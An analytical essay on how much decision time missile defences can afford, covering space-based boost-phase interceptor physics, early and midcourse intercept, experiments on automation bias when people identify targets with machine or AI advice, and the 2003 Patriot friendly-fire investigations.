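Interception in the boost phase avoids this problem but leaves very little time, so the interceptor has to start within several hundred kilometres of the point where it will meet the missile. If the launch site is deep inside a large country, the only usable place that close is in orbit. Satellites in low orbit soon move out of range, so the defence needs hundreds or thousands of them to keep one close enough.

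A hit during boost stops the engine but probably leaves the warhead intact, so the warhead flies on and lands short of its target. The defence therefore has to hit the missile before it is fast enough to reach any protected territory. The deadline depends on the missile's destination, which the defence doesn't yet know.

### What 30 seconds of waiting costs

In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) calculates how much a space-based defence loses by taking time to decide whether to fire. Wright tests Brilliant Swarms, a proposal from the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for 1,000 to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kg each, which would destroy missiles by ramming them.

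The attacking missile in Wright's model has a range of 10,000 km and burns solid propellant for 180 seconds. Older liquid-propellant missiles burn for four or five minutes, but American and Russian solid-propellant missiles burn out in about three, and North Korea's newest appears to take slightly less. Satellites can't reliably detect such a missile until about 30 seconds after launch, when it has climbed to about 7 km. The defense needs another 15 seconds of tracking to get its first firing solution, 45 seconds after launch.

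At 45 seconds, the defence knows that a large rocket is rising and roughly which way it is leaning. The missile has covered less than 10 km in height and distance, which reveals little about its type or destination. By 75 seconds it has travelled about 70 km and its first stage has burned out, confirming whether it uses solid or liquid propellant, which the defence needs to know to predict the rest of the boost. Wright therefore compares launching an interceptor at 45 seconds, which leaves no time to decide, with launching at 75 seconds, which leaves 30 seconds.

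The interceptor must hit at least 5 seconds before burnout, so it has 130 seconds to fly in the first case and 100 in the second. To cover the same distance in less time it must fly faster, and the extra speed takes a lot of fuel. Its final stage, the kill vehicle, weighs 95 kg with the fuel it needs to steer into the target. With a two-stage booster that adds a speed of v kilometres per second, Wright's equations give the interceptor's total mass in kilograms as

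95 / (1.1e^(−v/5.5) − 0.1)²

The part in brackets shrinks as v increases, so the mass rises steeply. The interceptor weighs about 610 kg at 4.4 km/s and about 1,775 kg at 6.6 km/s. Wright adds 40% for the housing that keeps it working in orbit.

The distance depends on how the satellites are arranged. In Booz Allen's original layout, 2,000 satellites fly in groups of five, and each group has to cover a radius of 950 km. Wright also tries spacing them evenly, which cuts the radius to about 500 km but leaves only one interceptor at each point. The mass of each satellite is then:

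| Layout and phase of interception | Launch at 45 s | Launch at 75 s |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of five, boost phase | 19,900 kg | Not possible |
| Groups of five, ascent phase | 2,620 kg | 10,900 kg |
| Evenly spaced, boost phase | 855 kg | 2,490 kg |
| Evenly spaced, ascent phase | 500 kg | 745 kg |

The "not possible" entry follows from the assumed acceleration of 15 g, or 15 times that of gravity. An interceptor that accelerated at 15 g for the full 100 seconds would cover only 735 km. Even the lightest satellite in the table weighs more than six times as much as the heaviest one Booz Allen proposed.

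The ascent-phase figures assume that the missile takes 30 seconds after burnout to release its decoys. This delay helps the defence considerably, but an attacker can shorten or eliminate it.

### Checking the cost with simple geometry

A rough calculation gives the effect of waiting in number of satellites instead of mass. If the defence could intercept right up to burnout, launching at 45 seconds would leave 135 seconds of flight and launching at 75 would leave 105. At a fixed speed, an interceptor's reach is proportional to its flight time, and the area it covers is proportional to the square of its reach. Waiting would therefore multiply the number of satellites needed by (135/105)², or about 1.65. With Wright's flight times of 130 and 100 seconds, the factor is 1.69.

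Wright keeps the number of satellites fixed, so waiting longer requires each satellite to have more mass, 2.9 times as much for boost-phase interception with even spacing. The same equations can be used to find how many more satellites are needed if the interceptor's speed stays fixed instead. An interceptor with acceleration a and final speed v travels vt − v²/2a in time t. At 4.4 km/s it covers about 506 km in 130 seconds and 374 km in 100. It also has to descend 100 km from its orbit to meet the missile, which reduces its horizontal reach to about 496 km or 360 km, respectively. The defence would then need about 1.9 times as many satellites in the same pattern. The simple rule gives too low a figure because it ignores the descent and the time spent accelerating, but it is close enough for a first estimate. The comparison also suggests that gaining decision time by adding satellites takes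 less total mass than making each one faster.

Waiting reduces the coverage of small interceptors even more. Wright considers a 240 kg satellite, three times Booz Allen's upper figure. It can cover a radius of 150 km if it fires at 45 seconds, without decision time, and 100 km if it fires at 75 seconds, with decision time. At a latitude of 45 degrees, 2,000 of these satellites would cover 23% of the sky if they fired at 45 seconds and, by the same formula, about 10% if they fired at 75. Closing the gaps would take about 14,000 satellites without decision time and more than 30,000 with it.

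Wright argues that partial coverage is in practice no coverage, because an attacker can track the satellites and launch through a gap. This is convincing for a planned attack, but less so for an accidental or unauthorised launch, which nobody would have timed to avoid the satellites.

How much mass waiting adds to the satellite also depends heavily on how long the missile burns. Against a missile that burns for five minutes, 30 seconds of decision time raises the mass only from 780 to 1,030 kg, even in the layout with groups of five.

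Earlier studies support the general scale of these figures. *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004) summarises a 2003 American Physical Society study, which put the earliest firing time at 45 seconds for solid-propellant missiles and 65 seconds for liquid-propellant ones. With no decision time, stopping a single solid-propellant missile would take about 1,600 satellites with a total mass of about 2,000 tonnes. Wright's evenly spaced constellation, also with no decision time, would have a mass of about 1,700 tonnes. The two estimates are only partly independent, because Wright takes the tracking time and the kill vehicle's steering requirement from the earlier studies.

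All these totals may be too low, because they allow interception until 5 seconds before burnout. The US National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) calculates that, to protect mainland Alaska and the western third of the United States from a North Korean solid-propellant missile, the defence would have to hit the missile 30 seconds before burnout. With that deadline in Wright's equations, a satellite that fired at 45 seconds would need a mass of nearly 1,900 kg instead of 855 kg, and one that fired at 75 seconds couldn't reach the edge of its area.

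### Firing at the wrong rocket

In Wright's evenly spaced layout, only one interceptor can reach a missile in some parts of the sky. If the defence fires it at a harmless rocket, the next satellite in the same orbit arrives about 54 seconds later. The gap left by the fired interceptor then travels round the Earth with the orbit until someone launches a replacement.

*Boost-Phase Intercept Systems for National Missile Defense* (Barton, Falcone and colleagues, 2004), the full report of the American Physical Society study, concludes that a defence often couldn't distinguish a space launch from a missile attack in time. It would then have to shoot at every rocket not cleared before launch. Because attacks are rare, most of the alarms would be false. The National Research Council also points to the consequences of destroying another country's satellite launcher or test missile by mistake.

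Clearing launches in advance would reduce the number of false targets, but only if other governments announce their launches and the defence trusts the announcements. An attacker could announce a satellite launch and fire a missile instead.

A defence that fires as soon as it has a firing solution may also use an interceptor on a genuine missile that is not heading for the territory it protects. Flight paths from North Korea or Iran to the 48 contiguous American states span about 40 degrees of direction, according to Kleppner and colleagues, and other headings lead to other countries.

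The attacker can exploit this by launching cheap boosters without warheads alongside the real missile. Wright expects that the defence couldn't tell them apart before it had to commit its interceptors. Barton and colleagues describe an attacker that fires shorter-range missiles first to use up the interceptors. Firing during boost avoids decoys released in space, such as balloons, but the attacker can still use decoy rockets, which cost more.

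The defence could also fire only one interceptor or one salvo, because it would not have time to see whether the first shot had hit and then fire again. Barton and colleagues calculate that less than 120 seconds would remain after firing at a solid-propellant missile and less than 170 after firing at a liquid-propellant one. The defence would have to fire almost automatically, and the National Research Council expects a computer program to make most of the decision. People would set the rules beforehand and, during an attack, do little more than confirm that the system seemed to be working.

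### Between burnout and the release of decoys

A defence that can't reach a missile during boost might still hit it before it releases its decoys, an approach known as early intercept. The Defense Science Board, which advises the American defence secretary, examined this approach in a study led by Fallon and Lyles. Their report, *Science and Technology Issues of Early Intercept Ballistic Missile Defense Feasibility* (2011), reviewed how soon after burnout American and foreign missiles began to release objects. It adopted 100 seconds as the latest useful time for a hit, but most of the missiles had begun releasing objects before then. Wright cites the same data as evidence that missiles can release objects within 10 to 20 seconds.

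In the board's model for defending Europe, the defence launched interceptors from land or ships 100 seconds after the attacking missile burned out, because it needed about that long to track the missile accurately enough to aim. A hit within 100 seconds of burnout was therefore impossible. The board then tried much more favourable assumptions, with batteries just outside the attacker's territory, launch at the moment of burnout, and interceptors almost 70% faster than the already fast ones in its model. Even then, the interceptors protected only a small area, and the board called useful coverage within the time limit "essentially impossible".

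The Missile Defense Agency (2011), which develops these systems for the Pentagon, objected that the board had judged early intercept by too narrow a standard. The board's instructions defined the early-intercept period as lasting until the final release of warheads and decoys, which in the board's data could come as late as 500 seconds after burnout. The agency also argued that the threat of early interception is useful even if the interceptor arrives too late to prevent the release. An attacker who fears early interception must release decoys sooner than is ideal, which makes the release harder to carry out, gives forward sensors longer to observe it, and gives small errors in each object's path more time to grow.

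These benefits are reasonable, and they don't depend on firing before the missile's course is known. But the agency lists them in its reply without estimating their size. They would matter most against a missile that must release several warheads one after another on different paths. A missile with one warhead can release it and its decoys together straight after burnout, so having to release them quickly would be little disadvantage to its owner.

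### More shots in midcourse

The board thought early interception mattered less than the interval between the first and last possible shots. A long interval allows shoot-look-shoot, which in the board's examples would save more than half of the interceptors. The saving disappears if the defence mistakes more than a few percent of surviving warheads for destroyed ones. Fallon and Lyles note that nobody had yet demonstrated assessment that reliable.

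Two changes affected this interval far more than firing a little sooner did. Putting faster interceptors at a single land site extended shoot-look-shoot from small pockets to nearly all of Europe. In a later version of the model that included the limits of real radars, the board disconnected the network that had let a battery launch at a missile its own radar hadn't yet seen. With each battery relying only on its own radar, the defence lost all its shoot-look-shoot coverage and most of the area where it could fire even a single salvo.

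The National Research Council reached a similar position. It rejected boost-phase defence as impractical for every mission it considered, but favoured intercepting early in midcourse, which it expected to allow more chances to shoot and more efficient use of interceptors. Intercepting in midcourse also leaves people some time to decide. A missile from Iran would take about 40 minutes to reach the United States. Detecting and characterising the launch would take about a minute and the interception 15 to 17 minutes, which leaves a few minutes to request and give permission.

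A defence can launch an interceptor during a missile's midcourse phase before identifying the warhead, provided that the warhead is within the interceptor's reach, because the interceptor carries its own sensor and can continue the search in flight. The National Academies trace this approach to designs from the 1960s, in which the interceptor would observe the objects with an infrared sensor for more than 100 seconds as it approached, then select one to hit.

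Even with time to watch, sensors may fail to tell warheads from decoys. Grego (2012), in *New NRC Boost-Phase Missile Defense Report Released*, criticised the council for acknowledging that decoys could defeat the existing midcourse system without insisting on a remedy. Wright still describes the problem as unsolved in 2026, and adds that intercepting early in midcourse makes it worse by leaving sensors less time to study the objects. An early shot leaves the defence time for another but is more likely to be aimed at a decoy. Early midcourse shots are clearly useful if the defence can reliably identify warheads, but otherwise it may use up its extra shots on decoys.

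### What AI tracking can and can't bring forward

Interest in boost-phase defence revived in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the national missile defence now called Golden Dome. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues for including interceptors in space, which could hit missiles before they release their warheads and decoys. Other layers would deal with those that got through. The paper also argues that cheaper launches and advances in sensors, communications, computing and artificial intelligence have made such a system far more feasible.

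In Wright's figures, thirty seconds of decision time raises the mass of 2,000 evenly spaced satellites from about 1,700 to 5,000 tonnes. Cheaper launches address this problem by making it easier to afford the extra mass needed to wait. By contrast, Wright reports that Booz Allen's presenters appeared to argue in March 2025 that "advanced tracking" with AI would let Brilliant Swarms fire very early.

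AI could shorten some delays. Decision time, as Barton and colleagues use the term, includes communication between parts of the system and estimates of the missile's performance, and software may speed up both. It may also extract more information from noisy measurements. Suppose a missile has moved 2 km sideways and satellites can locate it to within 200 m. The defence then knows its heading to within about 6 degrees, an error of 45 km at a meeting point 450 km away. Either halving the measurement error or waiting for the missile to move another 2 km sideways would halve the 45 km error.

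But much of the uncertainty is about what the missile will do next. Kleppner and colleagues modelled solid-propellant missiles that follow the same path for 110 seconds, then turn up or down by about 20 degrees and still reach at least 88% of their maximum range. At 45 or 75 seconds, these missiles have all moved in the same way. Any observation of their motion is equally likely whichever turn is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it can't change the odds, even if it is processed faster or with a better program.

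A program could still use information from before the launch, such as which missiles an enemy keeps at a site and how they flew in tests. That may make a good guess possible, but the attacker can change the flight plan. The radar network in the Defense Science Board's model was useful because it passed on data from another sensor that had already seen the missile, but no sensor can detect a turn before the missile makes it.

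An interceptor fired before the missile's course is known needs extra fuel to correct its own course. If AI allowed launch at the moment of detection, 30 seconds into the missile's flight, Wright's equations would reduce the mass of each satellite in an evenly spaced constellation from 855 to about 675 kg. Adding 0.4 km/s of steering to the kill vehicle would cancel that reduction and shift the interceptor by only about 40 km over 100 seconds, while Kleppner and colleagues found that the possible meeting points fill a volume about 100 km across. The National Research Council likewise concluded that firing earlier than it had assumed would be counterproductive, even if the defence detected the missile's launch instantly.

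Levi (2004), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues*, proposed that a ground-based defence fire several interceptors at the moment of detection, each towards a different possible course, so that at least one would be close enough to correct its path. Levi estimated that this would save 15 to 20 seconds. The method handles uncertainty about the course well if one base holds plenty of interceptors. In orbit, the defence would need several at every point, and three 675 kg satellites weigh far more than the single 855 kg satellite they would replace. Firing several at once also does nothing to show whether the rocket is a threat, so each false alarm would use up more interceptors.

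General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, described a broader role for AI in August 2026, saying the system would use it mainly to combine data from many sensors. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* also reports that Guetlein thinks space-based interceptors are physically effective and wants the competition to establish whether they are affordable and can be built in large numbers. The competing companies have passed the first of four stages, which covered design and component tests. According to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), flight tests will begin in 2027 and will require the companies to send an interceptor to a designated location in space. In a real attack, the defence would have to work out that location from the missile's first movements.

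## Experiments on people who identify targets under time pressure

The calculations so far assume that whoever approves a shot uses the evidence sensibly. Experimenters test this assumption by asking people to identify aircraft or soldiers, usually with little time and often with advice from a machine.

People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little checking. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Disuse, also known as algorithm aversion, means rejecting good advice.

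### Navy crews in a simulated Persian Gulf

The US Navy began its TADMUS programme (tactical decision making under stress) after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Researchers used six networked computers to simulate a cruiser's combat information centre, the room where officers follow tracks and direct the ship's weapons. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes the first ten sessions, in which each team worked through three scenarios. In the scenarios, possible attackers of uncertain nationality approached through heavy civil traffic, ignored warnings and eventually flew away. There was no right answer, so the researchers judged how each team reached its decisions.

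Expert observers recorded 148 errors. In 33 cases the team lost awareness of the overall situation, and in 21 it failed to act on something a teammate had reported. Teams gave standard warnings late ten times and early twice. In recordings, crew members also gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant an aircraft declared hostile. Waiting for better evidence doesn't prevent this mistake, because a crew can know a great deal about two aircraft and still confuse their track numbers.

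The teams also missed chances to get more evidence. A ship can change course to see whether an approaching aircraft turns to follow it, but only one team tried this. In the earlier calculations the sensors determined how fast evidence arrived, whereas these crews could have gathered it faster, which would have made each second of waiting more useful.

The programme then built a new display. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, explain that officers in the early tests had often stuck to their first assessment of a track despite what they learned later. The officers also misremembered basic facts, such as whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The display therefore replayed each track's past height and distance and listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, but left most of the judgement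 to the officers.

Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with a new display and two with only their usual equipment. With the display, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but the difference had disappeared by the late stage. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. The display didn't change the number of tracks they warned or illuminated with radar.

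The display apparently helped crews recognise sooner what they would have recognised anyway. That is valuable because, against the sea-skimming missile described earlier, launching at 35 seconds instead of 60 gives the crew three shots instead of one. But the display could also lead crews to act sooner on a mistake, and Morrison and colleagues report no count of shots at friendly or neutral aircraft. The officers rated the list of evidence highly as a way to avoid such shots, which is encouraging but is only their opinion.

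TADMUS also developed training for crews. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith report that training and displays had each improved performance under stress, and describe plans to test them together.

### Aids that are sometimes wrong

Other experiments use aids that give an answer, such as "friend" or "unknown", and vary how often the answer is right. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes an infantry experiment in which people fired a rifle fitted with an identification aid. The aid was right either every time or 60% of the time, and the experimenters also varied how well the shooters could see. The aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets they shot, and the size of the effect depended on visibility. Reliability had no significant effect on how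 many threats they missed, but the test statistics correspond to only twelve participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

People can also lose confidence in a good aid. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, showed students pictures of terrain and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted an automated aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted.

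A more direct remedy is to tell people how often the aid is right. *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested this with 24 people and an aid that worked like IFF and returned "unknown" for anything without a working friendly transponder. The experimenters told half the participants how reliable the aid was, and those participants adjusted their willingness to shoot more appropriately when its reliability changed. They needed that information to judge how much weight to give an "unknown".

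In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people match targets with weapons under time pressure. Reliable automation made them faster. When a usually reliable aid was wrong, people made worse decisions if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organised the information. With a less reliable aid, both kinds of help led to worse decisions when they were wrong. These results favour displays like the TADMUS one, at least where the officer has time to read them.

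### Advice from a person or an AI in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on how reliance on advice varies with people's background in AI. The experiment recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

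After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each participant had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the original answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the team member was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

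Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They followed a fully tested human most often, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human. Describing an AI as fully tested increased how often participants changed their answers by less than two percentage points, and people with little trust in AI mostly ignored the description. Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds.

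The effect of AI background was not a straight line. Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity with AI, factual knowledge and practical experience, then estimated how often people would change their answers after AI advice:

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
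| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

They interpret the curve as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some background rely on it too much, and experts use it more selectively.

However, the table measures how often people followed the AI, and about half of its advice was right. A better test is whether the changes people made helped. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background corrected an error, and the other half introduced one. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% of changes corrected an error. This supports the idea that experience makes people more selective, but few participants were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both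 knowledge questions correctly.

The task was also hard for most participants. They averaged 53% in the practice rounds, where guessing would have scored about 50%. Someone who is guessing loses no accuracy on average by accepting advice, even from an aid that is wrong half the time, so some of this reliance may have been reasonable.

### Cadets who received the same advice

In May 2025 the experimenters gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the aircraft's visible features.

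When the AI was wrong, the cadets changed a correct answer to match it about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores and AI background. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as fully tested as when it was described as still in training, while the description made little difference to the public.

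Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI make officers' trust better calibrated. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate training from the other differences between the groups. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets also scored 77% in practice rounds, compared with the public's 52%. In the statistical model, neither AI background nor practice score significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

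The cadets' response to the description is harder to interpret as good calibration, because the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, so a "fully tested" adviser was no more accurate than one in training. The cadets couldn't have known this, and it was reasonable for them to believe the description. In a real battery, believing such descriptions would help a crew if its test reports were accurate but mislead it if they were too optimistic.

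The study's figures for disuse are less informative. Kahn and colleagues count 45% of the public's responses to AI advice, and 44% of the cadets', as rejections of correct advice. But only about half of the advice was correct, so these figures would mean people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. That can't be right, because even someone who guessed would agree with half of them from the start. The count seems to include people who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it, so it doesn't show how often either group rejected correct advice or whether the two groups did so equally often.

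### How much a veto of a few seconds can catch

A short veto period is attractive because it weakens the defence only slightly. In the sea-skimming example, a crew that spends the first ten seconds checking the target still has time for four shots. But the person checking may not be able to find an error in that time.

Neither of these advice experiments tested this directly, because the limit of 7 or 10 seconds applied to a participant's own identification and the experimenters didn't compare longer and shorter veto periods. Cadets followed wrong advice 8% of the time, but that doesn't mean they would stop the other 92% of a machine's errors, because some of them had already made the same error as the machine and had no reason to object.

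A rough estimate can allow for this by assuming that the cadets were as accurate in the timed rounds as in practice. Out of 100 wrong recommendations, they would first identify the aircraft correctly in 77 cases, then give up the right answer in 8 of those, and so catch 69 errors. The same calculation for the public gives 52 minus 18, or 34. Both results are probably too high, since practice had no time limit.

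A real veto is also harder in ways that the experiments didn't test. Participants decided before receiving advice, while the operator of an automatic system usually sees the machine's label first. Participants who did nothing kept their original answer, but when a system fires unless someone stops it, an operator who hesitates or is looking at another track allows the shot. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure such errors of omission.

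Real operators also have more to watch than the participants, who saw one aircraft at a time. Hutchins and Kowalski put normal background traffic in the Persian Gulf at 120 to 180 ships and aircraft at once. The participants' AI adviser was wrong about half the time, far more often than a navy would accept. The results may therefore be too optimistic, because people check a reliable machine less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

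The stakes were also low. All participants were volunteers, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or make them more willing to fire at anything that could be an attacker.

Because real attackers are rare, a crew may still be too unsure to fire even when a second person confirms an alarm. In the earlier example, 1% of tracks were hostile, and a classifier that was right 99% of the time produced as many false alarms as true ones. Suppose a supervisor who is right 77% of the time judges each alarm independently. If the supervisor agrees that the track is hostile, the chance that it is rises from 50% to 77%, still slightly below the 80% threshold for firing at a possible friendly aircraft. If the supervisor simply defers to the machine, the chance stays at 50%, although the crew may believe that two sources agree.

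Even so, an imperfect veto can be worth having. The classifier in that example raises 99 false alarms and 99 true ones, and the supervisor would stop about 76 mistaken shots and 23 justified ones. With the values used earlier (k = 0.8, H = 100, F = 400 and c = 1), stopping the mistaken shots reduces expected loss by about 24,400 units, and stopping the justified ones increases it by about 1,800. If the false alarms are decoys instead of friendly aircraft, stopping the mistaken shots saves only 76 interceptors, or 76 units, while stopping the justified ones still adds about 1,800. The same supervisor, equally accurate and with the same few seconds, would then do more harm than good.

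## The Patriot friendly-fire investigations of 2003 to 2005

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot crews had to make the kind of identification those experiments tested. They shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. An American pilot also attacked a Patriot battery by mistake. American investigators classified their full reports, so the public record consists of official summaries, a British inquiry, press reports, and the work of John Hawley, an Army psychologist who read some of the classified material.

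### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. Such missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the crew had reason to think they were the target. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

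The crew had followed its rules, which allowed it to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, traces the misidentification to several earlier failures. Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many types in service worldwide, and a descending Tornado also met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

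The Tornado's IFF had also failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments didn't display. Ground staff had checked its encrypted code, Mode 4, before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. This probably made the codes harder to get, and it left the crew without the wider air picture. A power fault might also have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1, in which case the lack of the air picture mattered more than the lack of the codes.

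McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, concludes that the battery relied solely on Mode 4 for identification. A missing IFF reply may also have seemed more informative than it was, because the software already counted it as a sign of a hostile missile. A crew that took it as confirmation of the missile symbol would have used the same evidence twice.

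The Ministry of Defence puts the crew's decision time at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than 10 seconds. Neither specifies when that time began. The difference matters because the inquiry found that, if the crew had delayed firing, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. With a minute to decide, the crew could have waited for some of that time, but with ten seconds it could hardly have waited at all. Waiting also carried a risk, because a real missile might have destroyed the radar and killed the crew.

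The weapons control status is also unclear. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the battery was at weapons tight. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Texas television reporter who had travelled with another Patriot unit, describes Patriots as being at weapons free. The crew could fire in self-defence under either status, so weapons tight, the stricter of the two, would not have saved the Tornado.

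### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that batteries left their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The crew of a Patriot battery reported one of them to the battalion's command centre as an incoming missile, and the centre accepted the report. Seconds later, the crew of a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for them. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all tracking the same hostile missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation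 Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

According to the Central Command summary, the centre then ordered two launches. In Hawley's account, however, the officer in charge there said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Commanders had introduced the standby setting to give people a second look, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the officer either didn't know or forgot. The system therefore fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

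The summary doesn't explain how operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference created a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor, a newer type with its own seeker, searched for the missile and detected the F/A-18 instead. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army's history of the war also lists interference as a possible contributor.

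If the computer had mislabelled the aircraft, the track's speed should have revealed the error. Riggs's unnamed sources say that the crew could display the speed by pressing a button, but that the interceptors launched before anyone checked. If the track was false, however, it might have shown a missile's speed, and more time at the screen might not have helped. Interference could also have affected several radars at once, so the agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed.

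Riggs's sources add that the second F/A-18 also began to appear as a ballistic missile. A battery about 100 miles further south received orders to fire at it, but its officers had more time and held fire while they examined the data. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's aircraft saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the display and did nothing. These episodes are the closest thing to a comparison between hurried and unhurried crews in the war, and they suggest that waiting is better. But the sources are anonymous, and the battalion's data recorders weren't working, so nobody can check the timings.

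### The F-16 that attacked a battery

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to a Central Command statement reported by Fox News. The Defense Science Board (2005) wrote in the public summary of its review of Patriot's performance that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* adds that the battery's crew had taken cover and left the system in automatic mode, and that the radar had misidentified the aircraft.

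The pilot faced much the same problem as the Patriot crews. A pilot who detects a radar lock knows that someone may be about to fire, but not who it is, and waiting to find out could be fatal. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot had done the right thing.

Fear of Patriot may have made pilots quicker to fire. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. Some had dropped chaff, manoeuvred violently and called for help to make Patriot radars break their lock. The Air Force maintained that the F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot radar hadn't known it was American, but another pilot said that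 at least the radar could no longer target them.

### Warnings that never reached the crews

The Defense Science Board identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships also shared far less information than commanders assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. Yet friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, with coalition aircraft flying some 41,000 sorties during the war and Patriot engaging nine missiles.

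Hawley's team examined earlier causes, at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air defence school. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but its developers hadn't fully corrected the fault and the Army hadn't taught crews about it. Crews instead learned a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". They practised by rote, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias, which the experiments on advice also measured, but places most of the responsibility on earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

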